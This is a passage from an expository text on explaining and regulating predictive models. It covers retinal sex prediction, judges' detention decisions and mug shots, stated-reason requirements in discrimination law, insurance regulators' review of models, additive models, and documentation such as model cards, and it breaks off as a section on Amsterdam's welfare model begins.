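Medicine has a real example of a relationship that is reliable but unexplained. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, including the patient's sex, from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. The AUC for sex, where guessing scores 0.5, was 0.97 both for 12,026 people in a British study, most of them white, and for 999 patients of an American eye-screening service,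 most of them Hispanic.

Evidence indicates that eye doctors do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a retinal image, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). Their knowledge of the retina therefore gave them no reason to expect a model to succeed, though it did not contradict that result either. But the patients' sex was on record, so the researchers could check the model's predictions without understanding them.

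Poplin and colleagues looked for the cause with attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Ophthalmologists who did not know what each model was predicting examined the maps for 100 images. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, the maps came from separate, smaller models, and the more accurate network may have used something else. The maps also don't show how men's and women's discs differ.

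In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) responded to an attempt by Yamashita and others to list features that people could use, and noted that nobody had yet replicated the original result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a model that reached an AUC of 0.93. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) reports that this model's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 percent on photographs from another source. It also shows that researchers disagree about where the signal is, with Korot and colleagues' results pointing to the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, and a study by Munk and others pointing to the optic disc.

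Attention maps had failed to identify the important factors, so researchers studying the population of Kumejima, Japan, tried a more traditional approach. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024), they used an index built from measurable properties of the photographs. In a later study from the same project, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), they still described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

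A reviewer who accepted only relationships with a sensible reason behind them would have wrongly rejected this one. But Korot and colleagues learned only by testing that their model did worse on eyes with disease of the fovea. Without knowing what the network relies on, nobody can say which other patients it will fail on.

### Stories that would fit either result

Strange results often stop seeming strange because people quickly think of reasons for them. Selbst and Barocas call these reasons just-so stories, which make sense of the facts but are unreliable. They link these stories to what psychologists call the narrative fallacy, the tendency to mistake a coherent story for a true explanation. People also favor findings that agree with what they already believe. Selbst and Barocas cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described several studies in which people did worse than a prediction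 formula even when they could see its score. They overruled the formula because they thought they knew more about the case, and more often than not they were wrong.

One way to test a story is to ask whether it would also have explained the opposite result. Housman's theory that people who install a browser make active choices seems to explain why they stay in their jobs, but it would also have explained why they left sooner if they had, because people who make active choices go looking for better jobs.

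*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a simple mathematical reason why plausible explanations are so easy to find. Suppose every case has 100 yes-or-no features, all equally likely to be yes or no, and only one of them determines the outcome. Two cases with different outcomes will differ on about 50 features, so someone who compares them has about 50 possible explanations, only one of which is right. Each further such pair would rule out about three quarters of the remaining wrong explanations, provided that the outcome depends on only one feature. Human behavior is much noisier, and a person may stop at the first explanation that sounds good.

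### Giving an unexplained signal a name

Ludwig and Mullainathan developed a procedure for turning an unexplained signal into a hypothesis that people can state and test. They tried it on the decisions of judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, about whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, these decisions should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

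They trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. It accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in judges' decisions that was predictable from the available data. Because the network was predicting what the judge would do, this result does not show that a face reveals whether someone is dangerous. Age, sex, race, skin color and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as looking trustworthy, together explained only 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, so the network was also using something in the photographs that nobody had identified.

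Highlighting the important pixels did not help. For a network that predicted age, the resulting map highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would not show how a highlighted feature matters. For example, a map for a cat detector might highlight the whiskers without showing whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a cat.

Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots of people who do not exist. They gradually changed one of these faces in the direction that most affected the predicted chance of detention, using the second network to keep it looking real. In one example, the predicted chance ranged from 13 to 41 percent. Faces made this way differ in few ways unrelated to the prediction, whereas two real faces differ in many.

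Someone still had to describe the difference between the faces. The researchers might have seen their own ideas in them, as people do with inkblots, a risk they called the Rorschach test problem. So they gave the job to 54 people who were not researchers. Each person saw 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of detention, and then learned the answer. They started out barely better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67 percent of the time. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40 percent said that one face was better groomed.

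Next, 343 other people rated the real mug shots for grooming. Their ratings correlated with the network's predictions and with the judges' decisions. The researchers then repeated the procedure with faces matched for grooming, and about 22 percent of the comments described a fuller or heavier face. Defendants who were better groomed or had fuller faces were less likely to be detained. The table compares the effects of these two features with the effect of the charge.

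| Groups compared | Difference in detention rate |
|---|---|
| Quarter with the highest predicted chance of detention and quarter with the lowest | 20.4 points |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7 points |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 points |
| Violent and nonviolent charges | 4.8 points |

Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether people who know the courts had already noticed that judges are harder on scruffy defendants, which may seem obvious in hindsight. They asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. None mentioned any aspect of a defendant's appearance except race. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The staff predicted decisions from these photographs about as well as the network did, but they seemed to use different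 cues. The heavy-face result also shows how flexible hindsight is, since it would have been easy to explain if judges had jailed heavy-faced defendants more often.

Once the signal has a name, people can begin to evaluate it, sometimes immediately. Few people would accept an untidy appearance as a reason to jail someone, and the law does not list it as one. If a court trained a model to imitate its judges, the model might copy their habit of counting untidiness against defendants, and nobody would find that habit by reading the model's millions of parameters.

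Naming a feature also helps researchers see which alternative explanations to check. Untidy defendants might be more likely to have a drug problem, a mental illness or little money, and judges might be reacting to those things. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mug shots for signs of mental illness and poverty, and used drug arrests as an indicator of drug problems. After accounting for these ratings and arrests, they found that grooming and heavy faces still correlated with detention. In an experiment, they asked people to play the judge and randomly varied the grooming and heaviness of the faces. Participants were more likely to detain defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced, even when the criminal records were equally serious.

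The participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could establish the cause. They mention the possibility of varying the size of the screen that shows a defendant in a remote hearing. If judges are reacting to what they see, appearance should matter less on a small screen. Nobody could have derived this test from the network's raw predictions.

The procedure can only find features that people already have a concept for, because people have to name them. Grooming, heavy faces and all the previously known features together account for only 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the other 73 percent may be prediction error, and some may be features that nobody has named yet.

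## Requiring a reason for every feature

Finding a name for a signal after training takes a lot of work and may not succeed. Some legal scholars and regulators would rather keep unexplained features out of models from the start. Under such a stated-reason requirement, developers may use a feature only if someone can plausibly explain why it relates to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas observe that this guarantees an answer in advance, so nobody then has to ask why the rules are what they are.

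In the invented credit score, missed payments would easily meet this requirement and years at an address probably would too, but the browser would not. If the other point values stayed the same, the lender would still turn down the applicant with 595 points, though only for reasons the applicant could understand and dispute.

### Two proposals from employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. It also covers disparate impact, so if a hiring rule that doesn't mention race turns away a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones, the employer has to show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business.

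Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that a correlation with job performance should not be enough to meet this burden. Training searches for correlations, so any reasonably well-built model would pass and the test would be circular. Kim would require the employer to prove that the model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful".

To pass the first half of this test, the employer has to show that errors or unrepresentative records did not produce the correlations. Kim puts the burden on the employer because a rejected applicant would otherwise have to audit hundreds of thousands of records that the employer may claim as trade secrets. To pass the second half, someone has to know what the model measures and how that relates to the job. Kim doubts that every correlation could pass. One study found that people who "like" curly fries on Facebook tend to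 be more intelligent, and Kim thinks this correlation is probably an accident of the data.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2016) makes a similar proposal in a fictional court opinion. The police department of a city of talking animals has trained a hiring model on thousands of facts about its officers, including their favorite song by a pop singer. For applicants who otherwise resemble the officer in charge of the project, preferring one song adds 1.8 points to the predicted job rating, and nobody knows why. The department removed species from the data, but it has hired almost no herbivores since it started using the model.

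The opinion includes the records of four officers, which both sides accept as representative.

| Officer | Diet | Actual job rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The two officers with a score of 100 have an average rating of 100, and the two with a score of 150 have an average rating of 150, so by that measure the model predicts well. But it gives every carnivore the carnivores' average and every herbivore the herbivores' average, so the score provides no information beyond what an officer eats. Using the model with its cutoff of 120, the department would have hired Bert and rejected Charles, who turned out to be the better officer.

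Musical taste might predict performance because it reflects some quality that police work requires, or only because carnivores and herbivores like different songs. The fictional court rules that once the herbivores have shown a disparate impact, the department must give a causal explanation, not just a statistical one, of why its features relate to police work. If it can't explain the model, the department loses the case. Running speed is easy to explain, since faster officers catch more suspects.

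Selbst and Barocas object, as they did to Kim's view of the browser finding, that a hidden factor may explain the connection. If patience influenced both taste in music and police work, for example, the court would wrongly treat a legitimate signal as a stand-in for species. They also suggest that the department could add better features until species no longer helped, because a model gains from guessing an applicant's species only if species carries information that the other features lack. A fitness test, for instance, might separate Charles from Amy. This works only if such features exist and the department has recorded them.

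Both proposals require the employer to give an explanation only after someone has shown that the model disadvantages a protected group. A model without such an effect could therefore use unexplained features. According to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), Kim has since concluded that discrimination law is not enough and calls for combining it with broader regulatory oversight of algorithms.

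### Two defaults for strange features

Computer scientists tend to keep a feature that no one can explain, as long as no one has shown that it is faulty, but Kim, like Grimmelmann and Westreich, would drop it.

A simple calculation shows why neither default suits every case. Let *p* be the probability that the relationship is sound, *g* the gain from using it if it is, and *l* the loss from using it if it isn't. Keeping the feature is worthwhile on average if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, or

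*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If a lender would gain $50,000 a year from a sound feature based on applicants' browsers and lose $50,000 from a faulty one, it should keep the feature when the chance that it is sound exceeds 50 percent. If a hospital considers a wrong discharge nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission, it needs to be 90 percent sure that a feature is sound before relying on it to send patients home. A plausible reason for a feature raises the chance that it is sound, but so does a successful test on new data. This calculation doesn't address whether using the feature is acceptable.

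### Why regulators asked about credit and car insurance

American insurers have had this argument about credit history, which many have used since the 1990s to set car insurance prices. They calculate a credit-based insurance score from facts such as late payments and outstanding debts. It resembles an ordinary credit score but predicts insurance losses instead of default. Two people with the same car, address and driving record can pay different premiums because one was late with a credit card bill.

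The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reported to Congress in 2007 that the scores did predict claims, but that there was too little evidence to tell which of the proposed explanations was right.

Insurers argued that it was enough for credit scores to predict losses, since their business is to charge people according to their expected losses. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat, examines how policymakers responded to this argument. Policymakers kept asking why credit should have anything to do with driving. One answer was that people who are careful with money also drive carefully. Policymakers found this fairly persuasive, because it implied that people with bad scores deserved to pay more. But it also gave them a reason to object, since a person's credit can collapse after an illness, a divorce or the loss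 of a job, and insurers using the score would treat that person like someone who had spent recklessly. Many states responded by requiring insurers to make exceptions in such cases. California, Massachusetts and Hawaii don't allow credit history in car insurance pricing at all.

Kiviat's study suggests that people sometimes demand reasons mainly to judge whether using a feature is acceptable. The policymakers had plenty of evidence that credit predicted claims, but they wanted to know whether it was fair to hold bad credit against people. To judge that, they needed some idea of why the two were related.

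### The commissioners' "rational explanation"

State regulators later wrote this demand into their guidance for reviewing models. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members include the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted this guidance as a white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020). It mainly concerns generalized linear models, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a prediction, such as the expected number of claims. Most American car and home insurers used such models. The paper does not change any state's law.

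The NAIC's glossary defines a rational explanation as "a plausible narrative" that connects a variable, its treatment (the way it affects the premium), or both with "real-world circumstances or behaviors that contribute to the risk of insurance loss". The narrative must be "readily understandable to a consumer or other educated layperson". Insurers need not strictly prove causality, but they should give regulators enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary".

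According to the commissioners, explaining a feature helps a regulator defend an approved price to a consumer, legislator or journalist, and makes the regulator more confident that a correlation is not spurious, temporary or peculiar to one insurer's data. A false explanation can serve the first purpose if it satisfies a journalist, but only one that is true, or at least supported by evidence, can serve the second.

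The NAIC sorts its suggested questions for insurers into four levels, from those that a regulator needs to begin a review to those for serious remaining concerns. One level-three question is why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the predicted losses. Regulators typically ask it only if earlier answers have left them with concerns. The NAIC adds that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected", but advises that greater scrutiny may be appropriate if an insurer has no explanation. This is a compromise between the two defaults, because a strange feature doesn't automatically pass or fail.

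Earlier in a review, reviewers also ask whether the data bear a rational relationship to what the insurer is predicting. The NAIC gives the example of an insurer that uses murder or theft statistics to predict wind damage. That insurer should explain why it uses those statistics, even if the correlation is strong.

At level four, regulators can ask which variables the insurer tried and rejected. If an insurer tested 1,000 similar variables and kept the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001, the commissioners regard this as far weaker evidence than the same result for the only variable tested. The arithmetic supports them. If none of the 1,000 variables had any connection with losses, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.001 is

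1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

A list of rejected variables protects better against such flukes than an explanation of the chosen variable, because an insurer can invent the explanation after seeing the result.

Insurers objected that the paper introduced a causal test with no basis in law. State laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers have traditionally answered a charge of unfair discrimination by showing that a price difference matches a difference in expected cost. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, the actuarial profession's standard for classifying risks, supports them. The version then in force required actuaries to choose characteristics related to expected outcomes, but they could show that relationship by correlation and did not have to establish cause and effect.

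The objection is partly right. An insurer that links a variable to behavior that contributes to losses is making a causal claim, even if nobody requires proof. But the commissioners did not require such a claim for approval, and they left the disagreement open. The NAIC's list of topics for later work includes the importance of causality compared with correlation, with a reference to the actuarial standard, and guidance for regulators who want a causal or rational explanation of a variable. It also covers proxies for protected groups and disparate impact.

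### How insurance reviews work now

Many state insurance departments have no actuaries to examine a complicated model, so the NAIC's staff do technical reviews for states that sign an agreement. The NAIC's draft *Model Review Manual* (2025) describes the process. A state collects the insurer's documents and checks a shared database for an existing review of the model. If there is none, the state can request one, and the staff reply within two business days with a date. They then write a technical report for the state. After the insurer answers the state's questions, the staff aim to review the answers within 30 days. If important questions remain, the state arranges a call with the company.

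The draft limits each state to two new models a month. It gives priority to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors that operate in at least ten states.

The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any variable in it, and they do not analyze disparate impact or correlations with unlawful characteristics. Each state has to make those judgments itself. The reports are confidential to regulators, so a driver whose credit history raised their premium can't look up what the reviewers thought of the insurer's explanation, even though the commissioners' definition requires an explanation that a consumer could readily understand.

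An insurer's pricing model may treat a credit score as a single variable, even though a separate model calculated that score from dozens of facts. The NAIC calls the separate model a sub-model and advises regulators to review it the same way as the main one, starting with a list of its variables. Otherwise an insurer could give one sensible reason for using credit scores and never have to justify the facts used to calculate them.

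### Models with one curve per feature

A reviewer who wants a reason for each feature needs a model in which each feature has an effect of its own. Additive models are the most developed answer. For an applicant with features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, an additive model calculates

score = *c* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + ...

where *c* is a starting value and each *f* is a curve that assigns points to the values of one feature. The invented credit score is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model is of the same type, with more flexible curves.

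One popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves in small steps. The program starts with the same prediction for everyone. It then makes a small correction for the remaining errors using only the first feature, then another using only the second, and so on through the list, repeating the cycle for thousands of rounds. The sum of all the corrections that used a given feature is that feature's curve. A reviewer can view each curve on a graph and judge whether its shape makes sense.

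Developers can also add a monotonicity constraint, so that the training program rejects any step that would make the score rise with another missed payment. This builds part of the stated reason into the model, since anyone who can explain why missed payments matter can also say whether they should raise or lower the score. The constraint helps much less with the installed browser, because training would still give it 30 points for no known reason even if the lender required that it never lower the score.

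### Editing a curve by hand

Suppose the lender replaces the flat 40-point penalty per missed payment with a flexible curve and trains it on the 8,000 loans it did not hold back for testing. As in the earlier example, borrowers with two missed payments repaid unusually well because loan officers had picked only the strongest applicants with that record. The table shows the points the model learned and two ways to repair them.

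| Missed payments | Loans | Learned points | Forced to be monotonic | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,920 | −40 | −38 | −40 |
| 2 | 160 | −15 | −38 | −75 |
| 3 | 320 | −110 | −110 | −110 |

Suppose an applicant has lived at the same address for eight years and uses the browser that came with the computer. With one missed payment, the learned curve gives 600 − 40 + 40 = 600 points and the lender refuses the loan. A second missed payment raises the score to 600 − 15 + 40 = 625, and the lender approves it.

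A standard way to make a finished curve monotonic is to average the neighboring values that are in the wrong order, weighted by the number of cases:

(1,920 × −40 + 160 × −15) / 2,080 ≈ −38

A second missed payment no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either, which is still hard to believe. The method cannot do better, because it uses only the direction of the effect and no information about how the loan officers chose these borrowers. Someone who knows how they were chosen can draw a straight line between the values for one and three missed payments, which gives −75 for two and brings the applicant's score to 565.

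GAM Changer, a program that Zijie Wang, Rich Caruana and others presented in 2021, lets people make such edits on screen. They can select part of a curve and move, flatten or smooth it, or make it monotonic. The program recalculates the model's accuracy, shows which people the change affects, and keeps a history in which editors can note their reasons.

This edit will probably lower accuracy on the held-out loans, because the same loan officers chose those borrowers. The editor therefore has to justify the change with evidence about how the officers worked. Without such evidence, the editor can replace a pattern in the data with their own prejudice, and the resulting curve may look more sensible than the original.

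Editing a feature's curve after training has an advantage over deleting the feature: its points don't shift to a correlated feature. Suppose again that almost everyone in the records who installed a browser also had a paid email address, and that the lender records both. If the lender deletes the browser and retrains the model, most of the browser's 30 points can shift to the email address. If the lender keeps the browser during training and flattens its curve to zero afterward, the email address keeps only the points it received when the model was trained on both.

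### What readable models cost in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case that simple models are little or no less accurate than complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that complex models often do no better when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. Many equally accurate models usually exist for such data, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Developers who can read a model also notice mistakes in the data and fix them, which can make the next version more accurate.

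One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS. It also counts being male against a young defendant, which many people would find unacceptable and which is easy to see because the rule is so short.

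Recent comparisons disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Billa and colleagues cite a study by Kruschel and others as strong evidence against such a trade-off, at least for additive models. But in the first results from TabArena, a public benchmark launched in 2025 with 51 datasets, explainable boosting machines ranked above linear models and below leading complex methods such as CatBoost and LightGBM, which combine many decision trees. A ranking does not show how large the gaps are, and on a particular dataset there may be none. Still, a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year makes 1,000 more mistakes for every percentage point of accuracy it gives up.

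Billa and colleagues compared readable methods with each other and found that the choice among them matters. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a short formula did best overall. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which would do best on it. Methods designed to find especially compact models also took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". The study did not include complex methods, so its results do not measure how much performance is lost by giving them up.

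All these comparisons measure only the accuracy lost by requiring a readable form. Requiring a stated reason for every feature reduces accuracy further because it also removes features. An additive model can include the browser, sock color and favorite songs, each with a clear curve. The loss from excluding such features depends on how much they add to the familiar ones. It may be small for a lender with full credit files, but larger for applicants who have never borrowed, since the lender may have little other information about them.

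### Reasons made to order

A company that needs a reason will usually find one, because people are good at inventing just-so stories and the commissioners' definition calls for a plausible narrative. The requirement may therefore test a company's ingenuity more than its model. A large insurer can hire experts to explain almost any variable, while a small one may have to drop a sound variable because it can't produce a good story.

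Credit and car insurance show how much can depend on why a feature predicts an outcome. Perhaps people who neglect their bills also drive carelessly, or people who are short of money put off repairing their brakes. Or perhaps people who are short of money have the same accidents as everyone else but file claims for small damage that wealthier drivers would pay for themselves. All three explanations predict that people with poor credit will cost insurers more, but only the first suggests that they deserve to pay more for the way they drive.

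Regulators could make stories harder to invent by asking what else would have to be true. If the third story is right, the gap between people with good and bad credit should be large for minor damage and shrink for serious accidents, which nearly everyone reports. If the first is right, people with bad credit should also have more serious accidents and more speeding tickets. An insurer that makes such a prediction before looking at the data risks being wrong, so its explanation deserves more weight if the prediction succeeds.

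### Strange features that reduce disparities

Familiar features are not always the fairest. A lender can easily explain why it would consider credit history, income or home ownership, but these also reflect past discrimination in jobs and housing. An unfamiliar feature may help the lender find people who would repay a loan but do poorly on those measures.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan. Using only features with an obvious reason, a lender approves 800 of them in the first group and 500 in the second, where many people have never had a credit card. It then adds an unexplained feature, perhaps something about how applicants use their phones, and approves 850 and 700. The second group's approval rate rises from 63 to 82 percent of the first group's, and 250 more people get loans they will repay. Strictly requiring a stated reason for every feature would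 rule out the new one and undo both gains.

Phone use could just as easily be a proxy for race and widen the gap. The lender has to compare each group's approvals with and without the feature, and check that the additional borrowers repay, because asking whether the feature has a sensible explanation doesn't show which effect it has.

To do this, the lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Kim argues that developers should keep any data they have on race and sex, because a company that deletes the data can no longer test whether its model disadvantages anyone. Kim would also judge the effect of a model as a whole, since a feature that looks harmful on its own may be harmless or even helpful in combination with others. That fits the phone example better than reviewing one feature at a time. But if the approval rates remained unequal enough to count as a disparate impact,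 Kim's proposal would still require the lender to explain its model, and the lender could not explain the feature that had narrowed the gap.

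## Explaining how the model was made

That lender could not tell a court why phone use predicts repayment. It could still explain why it uses the feature, because it compared approvals with and without phone use and found that including it narrowed the gap between the two groups. Selbst and Barocas base their proposal on explanations of this kind. They would use intuition to judge rules that are obviously good or bad. For other rules, they want evaluators to ask what choices the developers made and why. Developers would have to write down these choices and reasons, and someone outside the company would have to be able to read them.

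### What an evaluator needs to know

According to Selbst and Barocas, an evaluator needs to know at least what values and constraints shaped the problem, how these entered the model, and how the model's outputs become decisions. They use credit scoring to illustrate all three.

Besides avoiding defaults or making a profit, a lender may want to reach people whom other lenders overlook. It may want to keep its legal risk low or do whatever it can get away with. Its money and skilled staff are also limited, and it has competitors. Before credit scores were common, lenders worked with borrowers throughout the loan to make sure they repaid, and banks first adopted scores to save that cost. A lender could go back to working with borrowers this way, but it would probably have to charge everyone more interest and might lose its customers.

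These values and constraints affect the target variable, the data the lender collects, the features it tries, how it treats extreme cases and much else. For example, traditional credit scorers tend not to spend extra money on data about people at the margins of society. Someone who has never borrowed may get a poor score because the lender chose not to buy better information.

Finally, lenders can use the same output differently. One may automatically refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 percent. A credit union that knows its members may send everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. The first lender would refuse an applicant at 52 percent, while the credit union would have a loan officer talk to them. Selbst and Barocas give a real example from Chicago, where the police had a model that listed the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in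 a given year. The city sought funding for the model by promising to provide these people with more social services, but in the end only put them under surveillance.

### An engineer on the witness stand

Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose credit score uses social-media data. The data predict default reliably, but nobody can say why. Journalists find that the score has a disparate impact on Black applicants, and some of the rejected applicants sue. The case then depends on whether the lender had a business need for this model, and whether an equally effective one would have done less harm.

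The applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with credit. The engineer can only reply that there is a connection in the data. Under a stated-reason requirement like Kim's or Grimmelmann and Westreich's, the lender has lost. The engineer might have saved the case by suggesting that people choose friends like themselves, so having friends with bad credit is a warning sign. But the engineer would know that this was a guess made after the fact.

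If the court also considers how the lender built the model, the lawyer can ask why the team used social-media data, and the team's records may contain an answer. Here is an invented example of such a record.

| Version tested | Correct predictions | Approval rate of Black applicants, as a share of white applicants' rate | Extra cost per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit file only | 84% | 62% | None |
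| Credit file and social media | 87% | 78% | $1 |
| Credit file and verified rent payments | 87% | 86% | $45 |

The first two rows help the lender, because social-media data made the score more accurate and reduced the disparity.

The third row helps the applicants because rent payments have an obvious connection with credit, predict just as well and reduce the disparity further. The lender rejected rent data because, for 100,000 applicants a year, it would cost $4.4 million more than social-media data. Selbst and Barocas think cost is a difficult excuse to judge and that courts would have to consider it case by case. They also note that people who sue over a model usually struggle to show what else the developers could have done. A record of the rejected versions would show those alternatives.

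Selbst and Barocas argue that the court should hear these facts, and that a rule based only on intuition would exclude them. They do not say that the lender should win.

### Kinds of records

Developers could publish their records from the start or keep them private until a lawsuit or an audit. Selbst has proposed a public version, an algorithmic impact statement modeled on the environmental impact statements that American law has required since 1970. The developers would explain their choice of target variable, data and features. They would also describe the options they rejected, including doing nothing, and predict the effects of each. The public could comment on a draft before the statement became final. Companies may not want to reveal their strategy, so Selbst and Barocas also consider private records that a court could demand.

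Other records cover less. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a trained model. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such records about a system from records the system produces, such as logs of what it did in each case. The table shows what each kind of record might contain if the lender in the running example kept it.

| Record | Subject | Possible entry about the 30 points for a browser |
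|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The data used in training | Most borrowers with an installed browser came through a partner website that turned away risky applicants |
| Model card | How developers trained and tested the model, what it is for and where it may fail | The lender has tested the score only on its own past borrowers |
| Impact assessment | Expected effects on people, and the alternatives | The lender considered leaving the browser out and found that it would approve fewer young applicants |
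| Log | What the system did in each case | Last month 212 applicants fell short of the cutoff by 30 points or less and did not have an installed browser |

The datasheet entry would give an auditor who had never heard of the partner website a reason to look at the browser.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll is more optimistic about what records can achieve. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because whoever deploys it must have had reasons for deciding that it was fit for some purpose. He says people can understand a system by learning what its designers wanted it to do, how they went about it and why they chose that way. If the designers simply ran a training program on whatever data they had, Kroll would call that malpractice.

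Kroll takes safety-critical engineering as a model, because designers in that field begin with properties that must always hold. If a pilot's control must always move a certain part of the wing, the designers may install several motors in case one fails. A lender could likewise decide in advance that another missed payment must never raise a score, and then test for this. Kroll points out that such tests are often the most up-to-date documentation of software, and reviewers can read them alongside the code.

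In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll examined traceability, a principle that many governments and other bodies have put into their AI policies. It requires developers to establish how a system worked, how they created it and for what purpose, and to connect these records to the goals of the people governing the system. Test results would not satisfy it if nobody could tell which requirement each test was for.

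Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, ask what the public needs in order to judge whether a system is justified. Their answer, design publicity, has three parts:

- Value transparency means disclosing the system's goal and, where this is not obvious, why and for whom the goal is valuable.
- Translation transparency means disclosing how the developers turned that goal into something a computer can measure.
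- Performance transparency means disclosing how well the system achieves the goal and how the developers tested it.

For example, the model that selected patients for extra care used cost as a measure of need. If its developers had published their reason for this choice, readers could have asked whether equally sick people have the same healthcare costs.

Loi and colleagues also explain why an account of a single decision can mislead. Suppose a rejected borrower learns that the decision would have been different for someone of another race. This looks like discrimination, but the developers may have included race to make errors equally common in every group. The borrower could find that out only from an account of how the model was designed.

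### What developers write down

Model cards are the easiest of these records to study, because developers have published tens of thousands of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43 percent, had a card, though those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. A program then searched the cards for the usual sections.

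| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The sections that an evaluator most needs were often missing, and those included sometimes lacked detail. Only 30.1 percent of the limitations sections, or about 5 percent of all cards, discussed limitations of the data. Evaluation sections that reported results tended to give one overall figure, which can hide poor performance for a particular group. Software that writes part of the card automatically produced 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact.

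Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of similar models. One person wrote all 42 cards, taking about 40 minutes each. A card written that quickly can provide basic facts about a model, but it is unlikely to explain which alternatives the developers rejected and why.

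A later and much smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), looked at 100 cards from the same website. Over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60 percent covered unsuitable uses, and only about 20 percent covered interpretability. The two studies differ too much in their samples and categories to show whether evaluation sections have become more common, but in both, developers mostly documented technical facts.

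Even a thorough record is of little use if it describes a different system from the one in use. Suppose a bank tests a chatbot on Monday and somebody edits its instructions on Tuesday. Monday's test report no longer applies, but nothing in it will show this. A reliable record would include a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the content that changes whenever the content is edited. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, read the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems. None recorded by default a fingerprint of the complete configuration, including the model version, its instructions and its tools. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 assigned version numbers, but a label such as "current" can later point to a different version.

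Azarang also examined 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for certifying their releases. Seven published nothing that an outsider could check the certificate against. Azarang could measure another seven, and five of those did everything they had declared.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The same year, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could do better, and they recorded their work in unusual detail. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* later obtained the code and documents. The main account of their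 investigation is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

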